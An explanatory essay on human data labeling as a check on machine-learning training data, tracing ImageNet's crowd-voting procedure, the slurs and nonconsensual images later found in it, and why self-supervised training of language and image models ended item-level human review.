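# Human Labeling as a Check on Training Data, and What Replaced It in Self-Supervised Training

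## Labeled data, self-supervised training and the meaning of oversight

In human labeling, people go through a dataset and attach to each item the answer that a machine-learning model should learn to give. This was long the usual way to prepare training data. The builders of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs for computer vision, paid people to look at pictures and vote on what they showed. The language models behind today's chatbots are trained mostly on text that nobody has labeled, and no person has to read a document before a model learns from it. The training text typically contains a hundred billion to a hundred trillion words and word-pieces, according to *Large Language Models* (2025).

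The switch to self-supervised training removed a step in which a person handled every item. Whether it also removed a safeguard depends on what labelers did, and could do, when they handled the items.

### Two loss functions

Take a photograph of a dog. The photograph is the training item; call it $x$. A labeler (a person paid or recruited to label or check data) looks at it and answers the question "is there a dog in this picture?" The answer, here "yes", is the label $y$. The model receives the same photograph and puts out a probability for each possible answer. A formula called the loss then turns the gap between those probabilities and the label into a single number, and training consists of adjusting the model's internal numbers, its weights, a little at a time so that the loss goes down. For supervised training, which means training on items paired with labels, the usual loss is

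$$-\log p(y \mid x)$$

or in words, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's answer. It is zero when the model was certain of that answer, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, the loss is −log 0.70, about 0.36. Had the labeler answered "no", the loss for the same photograph and model would have been −log 0.30, about 1.2. These figures come from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), where the example is a film review labeled "positive" or "negative".

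Jurafsky and Martin also work through one training step by hand. Their model starts with every weight at zero, so it gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The training example is a review with three positive words and two negative ones, labeled "positive". The step raises the weight on positive words from 0 to 0.15 and the weight on negative words from 0 to 0.1. The second change is in the wrong direction, but more reviews would correct it. If the label were "negative", both weights would change by the same amounts in the opposite direction. The label therefore sets the direction in which the model learns, and in this example a wrong label moves the weights as far as a right one.

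Now take a sentence. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a later draft of the same book, use "So long and thanks for all". Show the model the first word and ask for the next one; the right answer is "long", because that is the word that comes next. Show it "So long" and the right answer is "and". Six words yield five targets this way, and nobody had to supply any of them. At the last step the illustration has the model giving "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The next word is in fact "all", so the loss at that position is −log 0.44, about 0.82. Adding up the positions gives the next-token loss, a token being a word or a piece of one:

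$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1 \ldots x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and the tokens before it are the context. (Jurafsky and Martin divide by the number of tokens to get an average, which changes the scale of the loss and leaves the targets alone.)

Each term of this sum has the same form as the supervised loss. Predicting the next word is a classification problem in which every entry in the vocabulary is a possible class, the context is $x$ and the next word is $y$. The difference is that a person produced $y$ for the first formula, whereas here it is already in the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) therefore treats the order of the tokens as the supervisory signal. The defining feature of self-supervised training is that the target is part of the data itself. Besides next-word prediction, Bergmann, in *What is self-supervised learning?*, describes a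 version in which the model fills in words hidden at random within a sentence. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained a model to predict which caption goes with which image, using 400 million pairs from the internet.

A person has to label a photograph before it can be used for supervised training, because $-\log p(y \mid x)$ can't be computed without a $y$. In self-supervised training, a document already contains all its targets, so the model will learn to predict any document in the corpus, whatever it contains. Jurafsky and Martin give a few examples of what a model can pick up, including a little arithmetic from "The square root of 4 is 2" and an association between professors and male pronouns from many sentences that begin "The professor said that he". The loss is computed the same way in both cases. If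 a web page contained the sentence "The square root of 4 is 3", 3 would be the correct answer for that page, and only other pages with the right figure would counteract the error.

The supervised formula requires a label $y$ for each item, but it doesn't require anyone to choose that label carefully. A labeler who clicks through a batch without looking satisfies it as well as a conscientious one does, and so does a machine labeler, a program that does the labeling in a person's place. People can also read documents before adding them to a self-supervised corpus. The choice of loss determines only whether an item has to be labeled before the model learns from it. The people who build the dataset decide whether anyone reads the items, and how carefully.

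### Where the labelers went

Large language models go through both kinds of training at different stages. The first and largest stage, pretraining, uses the next-token loss on a broad corpus. The later stages, called post-training, shape how the pretrained model answers and acts. Jurafsky and Martin divide post-training into two parts.

In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with correct responses. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) calls this step "no different from pre-training" except that the dataset is much smaller and of higher quality. Because the loss is the same, the formula doesn't show whether the data was scraped from the web or put together by a person, example by example.

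Preference alignment brings back labels in the old sense. Each item is a context with two possible continuations, and a labeler, usually a person, marks one as accepted and the other as rejected. In the textbook's example, a user asks how to embezzle money. One reply declines and points out that embezzling is a felony, while the other starts with advice on fake expense reports. The model then learns to produce replies like the accepted one.

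People still label data for these models, and their labels considerably affect how a chatbot behaves. But they judge candidate replies from a model that has already finished pretraining. They do not screen the pretraining text, which is the source of most of the model's knowledge.

### Inspection, refusal and record

"Oversight" in AI safety usually means supervising a model or a system, whereas labelers worked on data that a model had yet to learn from. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) collects two definitions of "scalable oversight". Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of aligning a model in training with limited human oversight. Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 for the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. European law uses "oversight" in a third way,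 in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems.

Research on what makes a human overseer effective still applies fairly well to data. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer needs enough knowledge of the situation (epistemic access), the power to change it (causal power), control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Someone who can only observe does not qualify, nor does someone with what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives more practical requirements. Reviewers need usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, permission to intervene, and a way to do so that makes a difference. Without these, approval "becomes largely formal", and a high volume of decisions is one of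 the things that weaken these conditions. Anyone who has to work through thousands of pictures faces that risk.

For a training set, epistemic access means *inspection*, in which a person sees an item before the model learns from it. Inspecting every item this way is item-level review. Causal power means *refusal*, the ability to keep an item out of the training set. Anyone who can refuse single items, whole categories or entire sources has a veto.

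An overseer could have both and still be impossible to hold to account, so a review step can also provide a *record* of the decision that other people can check. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2020) makes the case for such records. It treats accountability as a sequence in which the people responsible share information, a forum discusses it and asks for more, and the forum then imposes consequences. The sequence can't start if nobody wrote anything down. The paper recommends that dataset builders keep a diary during collection and labeling, mainly to record their reasons, since computer logs can often show *what* someone did but seldom why.

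A process can easily have one of these without the others. A labeler whose screen offers only a "dog" button and a "cat" button inspects every picture but can't refuse any, so a private family photograph with a dog in the corner gets its label and goes into the dataset. An engineer who blocks a whole website refuses thousands of pages without reading any. A dataset builder can publish a complete record of the web addresses in a corpus even though no one on the team has opened the pages.

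Precision and recall measure how well a reviewer or program refuses items. Precision is the share of the items it flagged that it was right to flag. Recall is the share of the items it should have flagged that it did flag. Jurafsky and Martin show why accuracy is not enough with the example of a pie company that wants to find the 100 tweets about its pies among a million. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate, but it finds none of the 100, so its recall is zero. Accuracy is misleading in the same way whenever the items to keep out are rare.

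Suppose a better program flags 200 tweets, of which 80 are about pie, and misses 20 others that are. Its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%. Someone can check the precision by reading the 200 flagged tweets, but to check the recall they have to find the 20 missed tweets among the 999,800 that the program let through. Recall is therefore much harder to establish in a large corpus, and worried outsiders usually want to know what the program missed. Both figures also depend on human judgments of which items should have been flagged, so measuring a filter (a program that scores data and drops what falls on the wrong side of a threshold) still requires people to label some data.

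### Whether labeling was a check at all

On a strict reading, labeling was not oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to mitigate risk. They add that it "does not arise incidentally" and that an organization has to give people the role, train them for it and build it into its structure. Their definition concerns AI systems in use, so applying it to datasets is a stretch. But a labeler whose only task is to say whether a picture contains a dog clearly would not meet it. She would probably also fail Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions, since nobody has asked her to look out for harm.

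Gaube and colleagues, however, judge the *effectiveness* of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and a person can do that without having the job title. For example, a typesetter is employed to set type but may still stop at a libelous paragraph and alert the editor. Whether labelers ever raised problems in this way, and whether they had anyone to raise them with, are factual questions about particular datasets.

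Lao (2026), in *Position*, objects from the other side that human supervision never left, because unlabeled data still reflects many human decisions about which sources to use, what to filter out and what the model should treat as the same thing. Even in a raw web search for "tiger", most of the animals are centered and in a standard pose, because photographers framed them that way. These choices have measurable effects. In results that Lao cites for DINO, a family of image models that train without labels, more data improved the ImageNet score as long as the pictures centered on a single object, and the score dropped when the training pictures were more generic.

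That seems right, so it is too simple to say that people used to control the data and now nobody does. But the argument is about influence rather than oversight. The photographer who centered the tiger never saw the dataset, had no say over what else went into it, and left no account of the decision for anyone to check.

AI training lost a check when it stopped needing labels only if labeling had been one, and it may not have been. Labelers may have looked only for the object they were asked to label, such as a dog, and missed everything else in the picture. They may have noticed a problem but had no way to report it, or reported it without recording why. If this was generally the case, doing without labels mostly just saved money.

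## How human labelers reviewed ImageNet, and what they let through

ImageNet's builders published their labeling procedure in detail, and other researchers later re-examined the images. Together, their papers show fairly well what the labelers rejected and what they let through.

By August 2014, ImageNet held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The name "ImageNet" often refers only to the 1,000 categories and roughly 1.2 million training pictures of a yearly image-recognition contest that began in 2010. Those training pictures came straight from the full dataset, so the same labelers had approved them.

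### A dictionary and some search engines

ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges those sets in a tree, where "husky" sits under "working dog" and "working dog" under "dog". Deng, Dong and colleagues introduced the dataset in the 2009 paper *ImageNet*. They aimed to illustrate most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun sets with 500 to 1,000 clean pictures each.

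The ImageNet team collected candidate images by sending each set of synonyms to several search engines. A poster from ImageNet (2009) lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. Each engine returned at most a thousand pictures per query, so the team added more queries. For "whippet" it also tried "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and it repeated its searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, it had an average of more than 10,000 candidates per category.

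Most of the candidate images found by image search were wrong. Deng and colleagues put the accuracy of image search at about 10%, a figure they took from the team behind an earlier dataset, Tiny Images. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who launched ImageNet with Kai Li in 2007, reported in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things* (2010) that 26% of the candidates for mammals were right. The share varied hugely between animals. It was 80% for the bottlenose dolphin and 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.

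Someone had to throw out the rest. Li estimated the work for 40,000 categories, with three people checking each picture at a rate of two pictures a second:

$$\frac{40{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 3}{2 \text{ per second}} = 600{,}000{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 19 \text{ years}$$

*Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) recounts that the ImageNet team first tried undergraduates as labelers, then considered having algorithms share the work. Its moral was "No graduate students would want to do this project!" The team decided against relying on machine labelers because a machine-made dataset can only be as good as the best algorithms of its time. They chose people for the quality of the labels, and nothing in the account suggests that they also wanted people to catch harmful pictures.

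### How the voting worked

In 2008 the team found Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where anyone can post small paid tasks. Each worker saw the definition of one category, a link to its Wikipedia page and a grid of candidate pictures, and had to click every picture that contained the object. Deng and colleagues wanted variety, so they encouraged workers to accept pictures even if they were cluttered or something partly hid the object. In effect, they asked workers to disregard everything in the picture except the object.

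Some workers didn't read the definitions, which mattered for words such as "keyboard" (in one WordNet sense, a rack with hooks for hanging keys). Li's team added a short quiz on the definition. Workers also disagreed. Deng and colleagues asked six workers whether each of three pictures showed a Burmese cat. All six said yes to one picture, four to another, and three to the last.

The team therefore collected several votes per picture, and let the number depend on the category. For each category it took a random sample of candidates and got at least ten workers to vote on each. From these votes it worked out how likely a picture was to be a good one, given any particular combination of yes and no. For all the other candidates it then kept collecting votes until the probability reached a threshold fixed in advance. Deng and colleagues give these values for two categories:

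| Votes so far | "Cat" | "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 no | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 2 no | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Suppose the threshold is 0.95. A cat picture passes after two yes votes, at 0.97. A Burmese cat picture has only reached 0.83 by then, and a third yes brings it to 0.90, so it has to go back for more. (Deng and colleagues thought that a Burmese cat might need five voters.)

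The table also shows how much a single no vote counted. A cat picture with two yes votes and one no scores 0.85, the same as with one yes vote alone, and voting continues. One labeler's objection could delay a picture's acceptance, but other labelers could outvote her.

The table's probabilities are circular because they came from workers' own votes, in the sample with ten or more votes per picture. As Deng and colleagues describe the procedure, no expert settled which pictures in that sample showed Burmese cats. The table therefore seems to measure how well two or three workers predict the opinion of ten. If most people mistake some other brown cat for a Burmese, a group of ten probably will too.

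### How much the labelers refused

Deng and colleagues tested the result by sampling 80 categories from different depths of the tree and having a separate group of people check the pictures. On average, 99.7% were labeled correctly. This figure measures the precision of the admitted pictures. It doesn't count the good pictures that voters rejected, though these mattered little with 10,000 candidates to choose from. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 of the contest's test pictures by hand and found 5 errors, also an accuracy of 99.7%.

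Tiny Images also collected its pictures by sending WordNet's nouns to image search engines, but no one checked the results, about 80 million pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Deng and colleagues estimate that 10% to 25% of those pictures were clean. They made a competing dataset, but their own data are consistent with the estimate, since only about a quarter of ImageNet's candidate mammal pictures were right before the workers voted. They also tried a simple recognition method on ImageNet's pictures before and after the cleaning, and it worked better on the cleaned set.

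Li (2013) reported in a later talk that more than 50,000 workers had looked at more than 160 million pictures and made more than 550 million yes/no decisions, or about 3.4 per picture. The dataset had 14 million pictures by then, so the workers had rejected about 91% of those they saw.

That percentage assumes 160 million candidate images, but Li has also given a much larger number. In another talk, transcribed on digitalcast.jp, she said the workers sorted "nearly a billion candidate images", which would put the share rejected above 98%. But 550 million decisions are too few to cover a billion images even once, and 10,000 candidates for each of 21,841 categories would be about 218 million, much closer to the lower figure. Perhaps the billion includes everything the team downloaded, duplicates included. The safest estimate is that the workers rejected somewhat over nine in ten candidates.

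ImageNet's labelers rejected nine in ten of the pictures the search engine returned, but they checked only whether each picture showed the right object.

### Right answers to a narrow question

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, re-examined 10,000 of the contest's pictures, ten from each category. For each picture, they gathered about 14 possible labels: ImageNet's own and the top predictions of ten models. They then asked new labelers about each label separately, using the same form of question the original workers had seen, "Does this picture contain an X?" For nearly 40% of the pictures, the labelers accepted some other label at least as often as ImageNet's. They sometimes accepted as many as ten different labels for a picture of a single object.

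The researchers also showed labelers the plausible labels side by side and had them choose one for each object. The labelers picked far fewer labels this way, so much of the earlier confusion had come from the form of the question. The results also showed that more than a fifth of the pictures contained objects from several categories, and that ImageNet's label often didn't name the main one. For example, a picture that most people would call a stage is labeled "acoustic guitar".

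These results don't contradict the 99.7%. There is a guitar on the stage, so a worker who is asked about guitars should say yes. The original workers never learned what the other categories were, and without that they couldn't know which differences mattered. The contest has 24 breeds of terrier. Someone who sees one breed under the name of another, with no idea that the dataset keeps them apart, will most likely say yes. Nor is 40% an error rate, because some of the rival labels are near-synonyms and just as correct. ("Laptop" and "notebook" are separate categories, for instance.)

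A person who attempted the contest's task, with five guesses per picture from all 1,000 categories, had an error rate of 5.1%. Li and Deng list being unaware of a category as one cause of the errors.

The search engine had more influence on the labels than it appears from the voting, because it proposed each label and the workers could only agree or disagree. Tsipras and colleagues conclude that the workers may have been unable to correct the engine's mistakes when the wrong picture looked enough like the right one.

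### Categories that no labeler chose

WordNet has thousands of nouns for people, and some of them are slurs. In 2009 the research team removed every category that WordNet's dictionary note described as "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or a "slur". Many insults had no such note, so they stayed. The team then gave workers photographs of people and asked whether each one showed an example of the insult.

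Ten years later, Yang, Qinami and colleagues, including Li and Deng, reviewed the names in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019). Twelve graduate students went through all 2,832 person categories and flagged any that could be unsafe. They flagged 1,593, or 56%. Those categories held 600,040 pictures, about 4% of all those in ImageNet.

The students defined "unsafe" broadly, to cover profanity and slurs but also words that could offend when applied to a stranger's photograph, such as "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist". The 1,593 therefore include words that are not slurs, and another dozen people would have drawn the line elsewhere. Still, the review took little work. Twelve people could read the whole list of names, whereas going through the pictures took some 50,000 workers several years, and none of those workers had been asked to review the list.

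Yang and colleagues then asked whether the 1,239 remaining categories could be seen in a photograph. Crowd workers rated how easily each word brought a picture to mind, from 1 to 5, and only 158 categories scored 4 or more. Those that scored lower included "policyholder", "great-niece" and "epidemiologist". The researchers chose the cutoff themselves, and some of the ratings are odd. For example, "daughter" got a 5.0, though nothing in a photograph shows that a woman is somebody's daughter. Even allowing generously for both problems, most of the person categories were ones that no one could have judged by looking at a picture. Keeping only the 158 would leave 133,697 of about 1.18 million pictures, or 11%.

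How did pictures of policyholders get through a vote? Yang and colleagues offer several explanations:

- The voting rule demanded more agreement for difficult categories, which cut down the number of pictures but kept the category alive as long as a few passed. With thousands of candidates, a few usually did.
- People tend to say yes when someone asks them whether a thing is in a picture.
- Search engines return the most distinctive pictures they have. A search for "Bahamian" brings up people in traditional costume, and workers confirm them because they look the part.

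WordNet defines the category "ancient" as a person who lived in ancient times. The search engines returned images of ancient artifacts for it, some with no person in them, and the workers approved those too.

Models can learn a search engine's stereotypes from labels that workers have approved. Yang and colleagues trained a model on 143 of the safe categories, with 1,000 pictures from each. It recognized 63.8% of the test pictures from categories that people can easily picture, and 53.0% of those from the others. Guessing would have got under 1%. The model reached 89% for "ancient", presumably because old objects look alike.

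ImageNet's category names would probably have been about the same without labelers, judging by Tiny Images, which had none. Both datasets took their category names from WordNet, and both ended up with slurs among them, even though ImageNet had tens of thousands of labelers. In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) found that the categories in Tiny Images included a racial slur against Black people, with photographs filed under it. The dataset's curators withdrew it after the press covered an early version of the paper, but other researchers had already used it to build the widely used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets. The labelers' votes made ImageNet's pictures much more likely to match their labels, but had no visible effect on whether offensive labels stayed in the dataset.

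### Pictures that matched their labels

Only three of the contest's 1,000 categories are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), so the offensive names hardly affect the part of ImageNet that most researchers use. Prabhu and Birhane still found people in 83,436 of the contest's pictures when they ran face-detection programs over them, and by their count none of those pictures was included with the consent of the people in it.

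They also looked for pornography and for pictures taken without the subject's knowledge. They used a program to score each category for nudity, and the scores led them to five clothing categories, including "bikini", "miniskirt" and "brassiere". They searched these by hand and found about sixty pictures (62 in their summary, 61 in their data table) that showed exposed genitals, pornography, voyeuristic shots of women on beaches, or views up women's skirts. With commercial face-search engines, they could easily identify women in pictures of this kind, including teachers and doctors.

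Sixty is a tiny number among more than a million pictures, but it is a minimum, because the search concentrated on the categories where the program gave high scores. More importantly for the labeling, every one of these pictures may have been labeled correctly. A photograph taken up a woman's skirt does contain a miniskirt. A conscientious worker would have clicked on it, and so would nearly everyone else, so repeated voting gives no protection against this kind of picture.

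Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, searched more widely with a program. They adapted CLIP, which Radford and colleagues had trained on captioned images from the web, using a small collection of photographs that people had rated as morally good or bad. The program flagged 40,501 of the contest's pictures, about 3%. The largest groups were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, which belong in a dataset of objects. The program also flagged hundreds of ticks and spiders.

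The more disturbing finds were scattered through harmless categories: swastikas under "mailbag", people in Ku Klux Klan robes under "drum", a bathtub stained with blood under "tub" and exposed genitals under "bookshop". Prabhu and Birhane's hand survey had missed several misogynistic pictures, including one of an injured woman in an abaya. This is unsurprising, since a search for nudity would not start with categories like "bookshop". Schramowski and colleagues recommend that people review the flagged pictures rather than delete them all, which is reasonable given how many show guillotines and spiders. Unlike the hand survey, the program did cover every category.

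At least one worker, and usually several, had already looked at each of these pictures. Prabhu and Birhane believe that explicit instructions to the workers could have kept such pictures out. This is convincing for visible nudity, swastikas and blood, which anybody can see and workers could have reported with a second button under each picture. It is less convincing for consent, because workers can't always judge it from the picture. A photograph taken up a skirt is easy to recognize, but a beach photograph taken in secret can look just like a holiday snapshot, and a worker has no way to find out which it is.

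### The labelers' position

According to Li and Deng, about 49,000 people from 167 countries worked on ImageNet between 2007 and 2010. If they made 550 million decisions, each person made around 11,000 on average. At two pictures a second, the speed Li assumed in her planning, that is an hour and a half of work per person, though some people surely did far more than others. A labeler can recognize a cat in half a second, but would need longer to consider whether the woman in a picture knew about the camera. Because Mechanical Turk pays by the task, anyone who stopped to consider this would have earned less per hour.

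How much ImageNet paid its labelers is hard to establish. In her 2010 talk, Li showed a slide that read "So are we exploiting chained prisoners?" and followed it with survey data on Mechanical Turk workers, on which she marked a typical Stanford graduate student's income. The data gives an idea of who the workers were, but not of what ImageNet paid them. Prabhu and Birhane are more critical, and count image labeling among the kinds of work that exploit underpaid gig workers.

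Research papers often leave out details about the people who labeled their data. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu et al., 2020) examined 74 papers that used new human labels, mostly for Twitter posts. Of these, 24% gave no information on who did the labeling. Eleven used crowd workers, and none of those reported what the workers were paid.

*"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up covering fields from medicine to the humanities, found larger gaps in reporting. Of the 45 papers with new human labels, 42% did not identify the labelers, 84% did not mention training them, and 69% did not mention compensation. The other 31% used either volunteers or the papers' own authors, so no paper in the sample reported paying labelers money. Only six reported that more than one person had labeled every item. ImageNet's repeated votes and published procedure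 look careful by comparison.

Both samples are small, and a paper can leave out things that its authors did properly. Even so, the omission is a problem for accountability, because outsiders can't tell whether the labelers were in a position to object.

Geiger and colleagues did the labeling themselves for their 2021 study. Several of them read each paper independently, and all of them gave the same answer only 48% of the time. They then met every week to discuss the disagreements, and usually found that one of them had noticed something the others had missed. ImageNet's workers had no such meetings, so if one of them noticed something the others had missed, it went into the table as a single dissenting vote.

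Workers had some ways to object. Li's list of improvements to the task includes a way for them to give feedback, such as reporting categories that can't be illustrated. Voting could also leave a category empty, since Deng and colleagues mention some in which no picture ever won a majority. So in principle the workers could have stopped "policyholder" by reporting it or by rejecting every picture. Yet ten years later, ImageNet still had 1,081 person categories that Yang and colleagues considered impossible to illustrate. Either few workers reported them or the team didn't act on the reports. If a worker protested a slur by selecting no pictures, her response would have looked the same as that of someone who found no match, and other people's votes would have replaced hers.

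Labelers could collectively reject the match between a picture and a word, but they couldn't remove the picture itself. When the contest's organizers needed training pictures for a new task, detecting every object in a scene, they reused pictures that workers had voted down. A picture rejected as an "animal" could serve as an example of a scene with no animal in it, once someone had confirmed that there was none. Russakovsky and colleagues report that 24% of the training pictures for that task were former rejects. The research team decided whether to exclude a picture, a category or a website altogether.

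## What changed when training stopped needing labels

ImageNet's builders paid people to look at pictures because they needed labels. Catching any other problems was a by-product. Self-supervised training made the labels unnecessary, so the payments stopped and the human review ended with them, without anyone having to decide that it was worthless. Anyone who wanted to keep it would have had to justify it as a separate expense, since the new objective works just as well on documents that no one has read.

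Training without labels saved a lot of money. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) put the cost of labeling ImageNet at an estimated several million dollars. They also point out that labeling had restricted the data. Every picture in the ImageNet contest had to show one of 1,000 objects, which excluded whole kinds of pictures, whereas a model that learns from captioned web images can use almost anything. Developers of language models also had to choose whether to pay people to review their data. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* explains how OpenAI collected the text for GPT-2, an early language model. It describes manual curation of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as "always an option, albeit an expensive one".

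### How long a review would take

Human review was practical for pictures, but training without labels gave no one a reason to ask for it. Li's plan for ImageNet assumed 400 million candidates, three checks of each and two checks a second, which comes to about 167,000 hours. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained an image model without labels on 142 million pictures, most of which a program had picked out of a web crawl in under two days. Checking each of those pictures three times at Li's speed would take about 59,000 hours, roughly a third of the ImageNet plan. It would also take 426 million decisions, fewer than ImageNet's workers actually made.

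Text is another matter. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open language models, counts 6.754 trillion tokens in 7.751 billion web documents. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute*, combined 190 studies and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI, so that is roughly 320 tokens a minute. One person reading the corpus once would need

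$$\frac{6.754 \times 10^{12} \text{ tokens}}{320 \text{ per minute} \times 60} \approx 352 \text{ million hours}$$

At 2,000 hours per working year, this is 176,000 years of work. The table lists it alongside the picture datasets, including the 1,689 million pictures used to train DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. That figure comes from *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026).

| Dataset | Items | Review | Hours | Working years |
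|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, as planned | 400 million pictures | three looks of half a second | 167,000 | 83 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million pictures | three looks of half a second | 59,000 | 30 |
| DINOv3 | 1,689 million pictures | three looks of half a second | 704,000 | 352 |
| K2-Horizon's web text | 7,751 million documents | one reading | 352 million | 176,000 |

The text corpus would take about 2,100 times as long as the ImageNet plan, even with one reading in place of three checks. It has only 19 times as many items. Most of the difference comes from the time per item. The average document is about 870 tokens long and takes nearly three minutes to read, while a person can recognize a cat in half a second. (Skimming would help, but even at ten times the speed the job would take 17,600 working years.)

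The 49,000 people who worked on ImageNet could still read the whole corpus in about three and a half years, working full time. At ten dollars an hour, this would cost $3.5 billion. A company would have to value the check itself enough to pay for it, because reading the text produces nothing that is used to compute the next-token loss.

### What went with the labels

Once training stopped needing labels, people had one less reason to open the files. BookCorpus shows how many defects can then go unnoticed. Researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT built this collection of novels from Smashwords, a website for self-published ebooks, and Google and OpenAI used it to train BERT and the early GPT models. Its only labels were the website's genres. Years later, Bandy and Vincent (2021) examined it in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* and found that only 7,185 of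 its 11,038 books were distinct. Ninety-eight files were empty. The collectors had set a minimum of 20,000 words, but 655 files were shorter than that, so many books had probably lost part of their text.

Many of the books also contained copyright notices. One sentence instructing readers who had not bought the book to buy a copy appeared 788 times. Other notices prohibited redistribution even though the book was free. These notices are explicit, whereas a labeler usually can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it agreed to be there. When told about the dataset, one of the novelists said "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

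Reading all of BookCorpus would take about 69,000 hours, but opening every file for one minute would take 184 hours, or less than five weeks of work for one person. That person would surely have noticed the empty files and probably the copyright notices too. Even so, noticing problems may not have been enough to keep them out of the dataset. Several people may have looked at ImageNet's pictures of the bloodstained bathtub and the swastikas, and the pictures were included anyway. Labeling gave people a chance to notice problems, but ImageNet's builders mostly didn't ask the labelers what they had noticed.

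Labeling also kept items out by default. A candidate picture for ImageNet stayed out of the dataset until enough people had voted for it, and the workers rejected about nine in ten. A web corpus, by contrast, includes every document the crawler collects unless someone writes a rule that excludes it. ImageNet's workers rejected pictures only for not matching a word, so the check was narrow. But it took effect before any model had learned from the picture, and no one had to predict what might be wrong with it.

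Some dataset builders have chosen not to reject worrying content. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large open text corpus, argues that it is better to document such content than to eliminate it, particularly in data for general-purpose models. This position is defensible if the documentation is good, because researchers who know what a corpus contains can decide for themselves whether to use it.

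Labels are a form of documentation, because each one records a person's answer about a particular item. Tsipras and colleagues could dispute ImageNet's labels one by one only because every picture had one. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) gives another example from XTREMESPEECH, a labeled dataset covering four countries and four languages. The dataset's documentation is exemplary, but it describes the collection as a whole. In the Kenyan part, agreement between labelers was only 0.13, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An outsider can calculate such a figure only if several people labeled the same items and someone kept their answers. An unlabeled corpus has no answers to compare, so a description of the whole collection may be its only documentation.

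*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting problem *documentation debt*. Dataset builders incur it when they leave a dataset undocumented and let it grow too large to document afterwards. The term adapts an idea from software, where programmers who skip documentation leave the work to later maintainers. The paper proposes budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much data as the budget covers. If documenting meant reading, ImageNet's planned 167,000 hours would be enough to read about 3.2 billion tokens, or one part in 2,100 of K2-Horizon's web text. The paper doesn't demand that anyone read every document, but a limit of this kind would have ruled out most of today's corpora.

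BookCorpus is small enough to document after the fact, but Bandy and Vincent still could not fully explain why the files of whole books contain over 170 million fewer words than the files that split the same text into sentences. They suspected that the empty files were part of the reason but had no way to find the rest. They also had to get the original data through a security hole in the collectors' website (which they reported), because the public page now tells visitors to collect their own copy from Smashwords.

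The size of web-scale datasets only partly explains why outsiders know so little about them. *A Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (2024) agrees that such data are expensive to document after the fact, but adds that developers of language models deliberately avoid releasing information about their training data. If a company keeps good internal records but publishes none of them, outsiders know as little as if it had kept none. However, only a company that has records could fix the problem just by deciding to publish them.

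Less human review also makes it easier to corrupt training data deliberately. Carlini and Terzis warned of this in 2021, and *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) raises the same concern about automated selection from unverified sources.

### Human choices in unlabeled data

It may not make sense to speak of a loss if, as Lao argues, people never stopped shaping the data. In an ordinary image search for "cup", for example, most of the handles point to the right. Nobody labeled the handles, but a training set built from such pictures will have the same imbalance.

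Human choices also enter through the training objective. Many image models use contrastive learning, in which a program makes two altered copies of a picture, perhaps by cropping or mirroring it, and the model learns to treat the copies as the same thing and other pictures as different things. Someone had to decide which alterations leave the meaning unchanged. Mirroring a picture of a dog doesn't change what it shows, but, as Lao points out, mirroring a road sign can reverse its meaning. Cropping works for a portrait of a dog, since both crops show the dog, but two crops from a street scene may show a bus and a shop window, which the model then learns to treat as the same thing.

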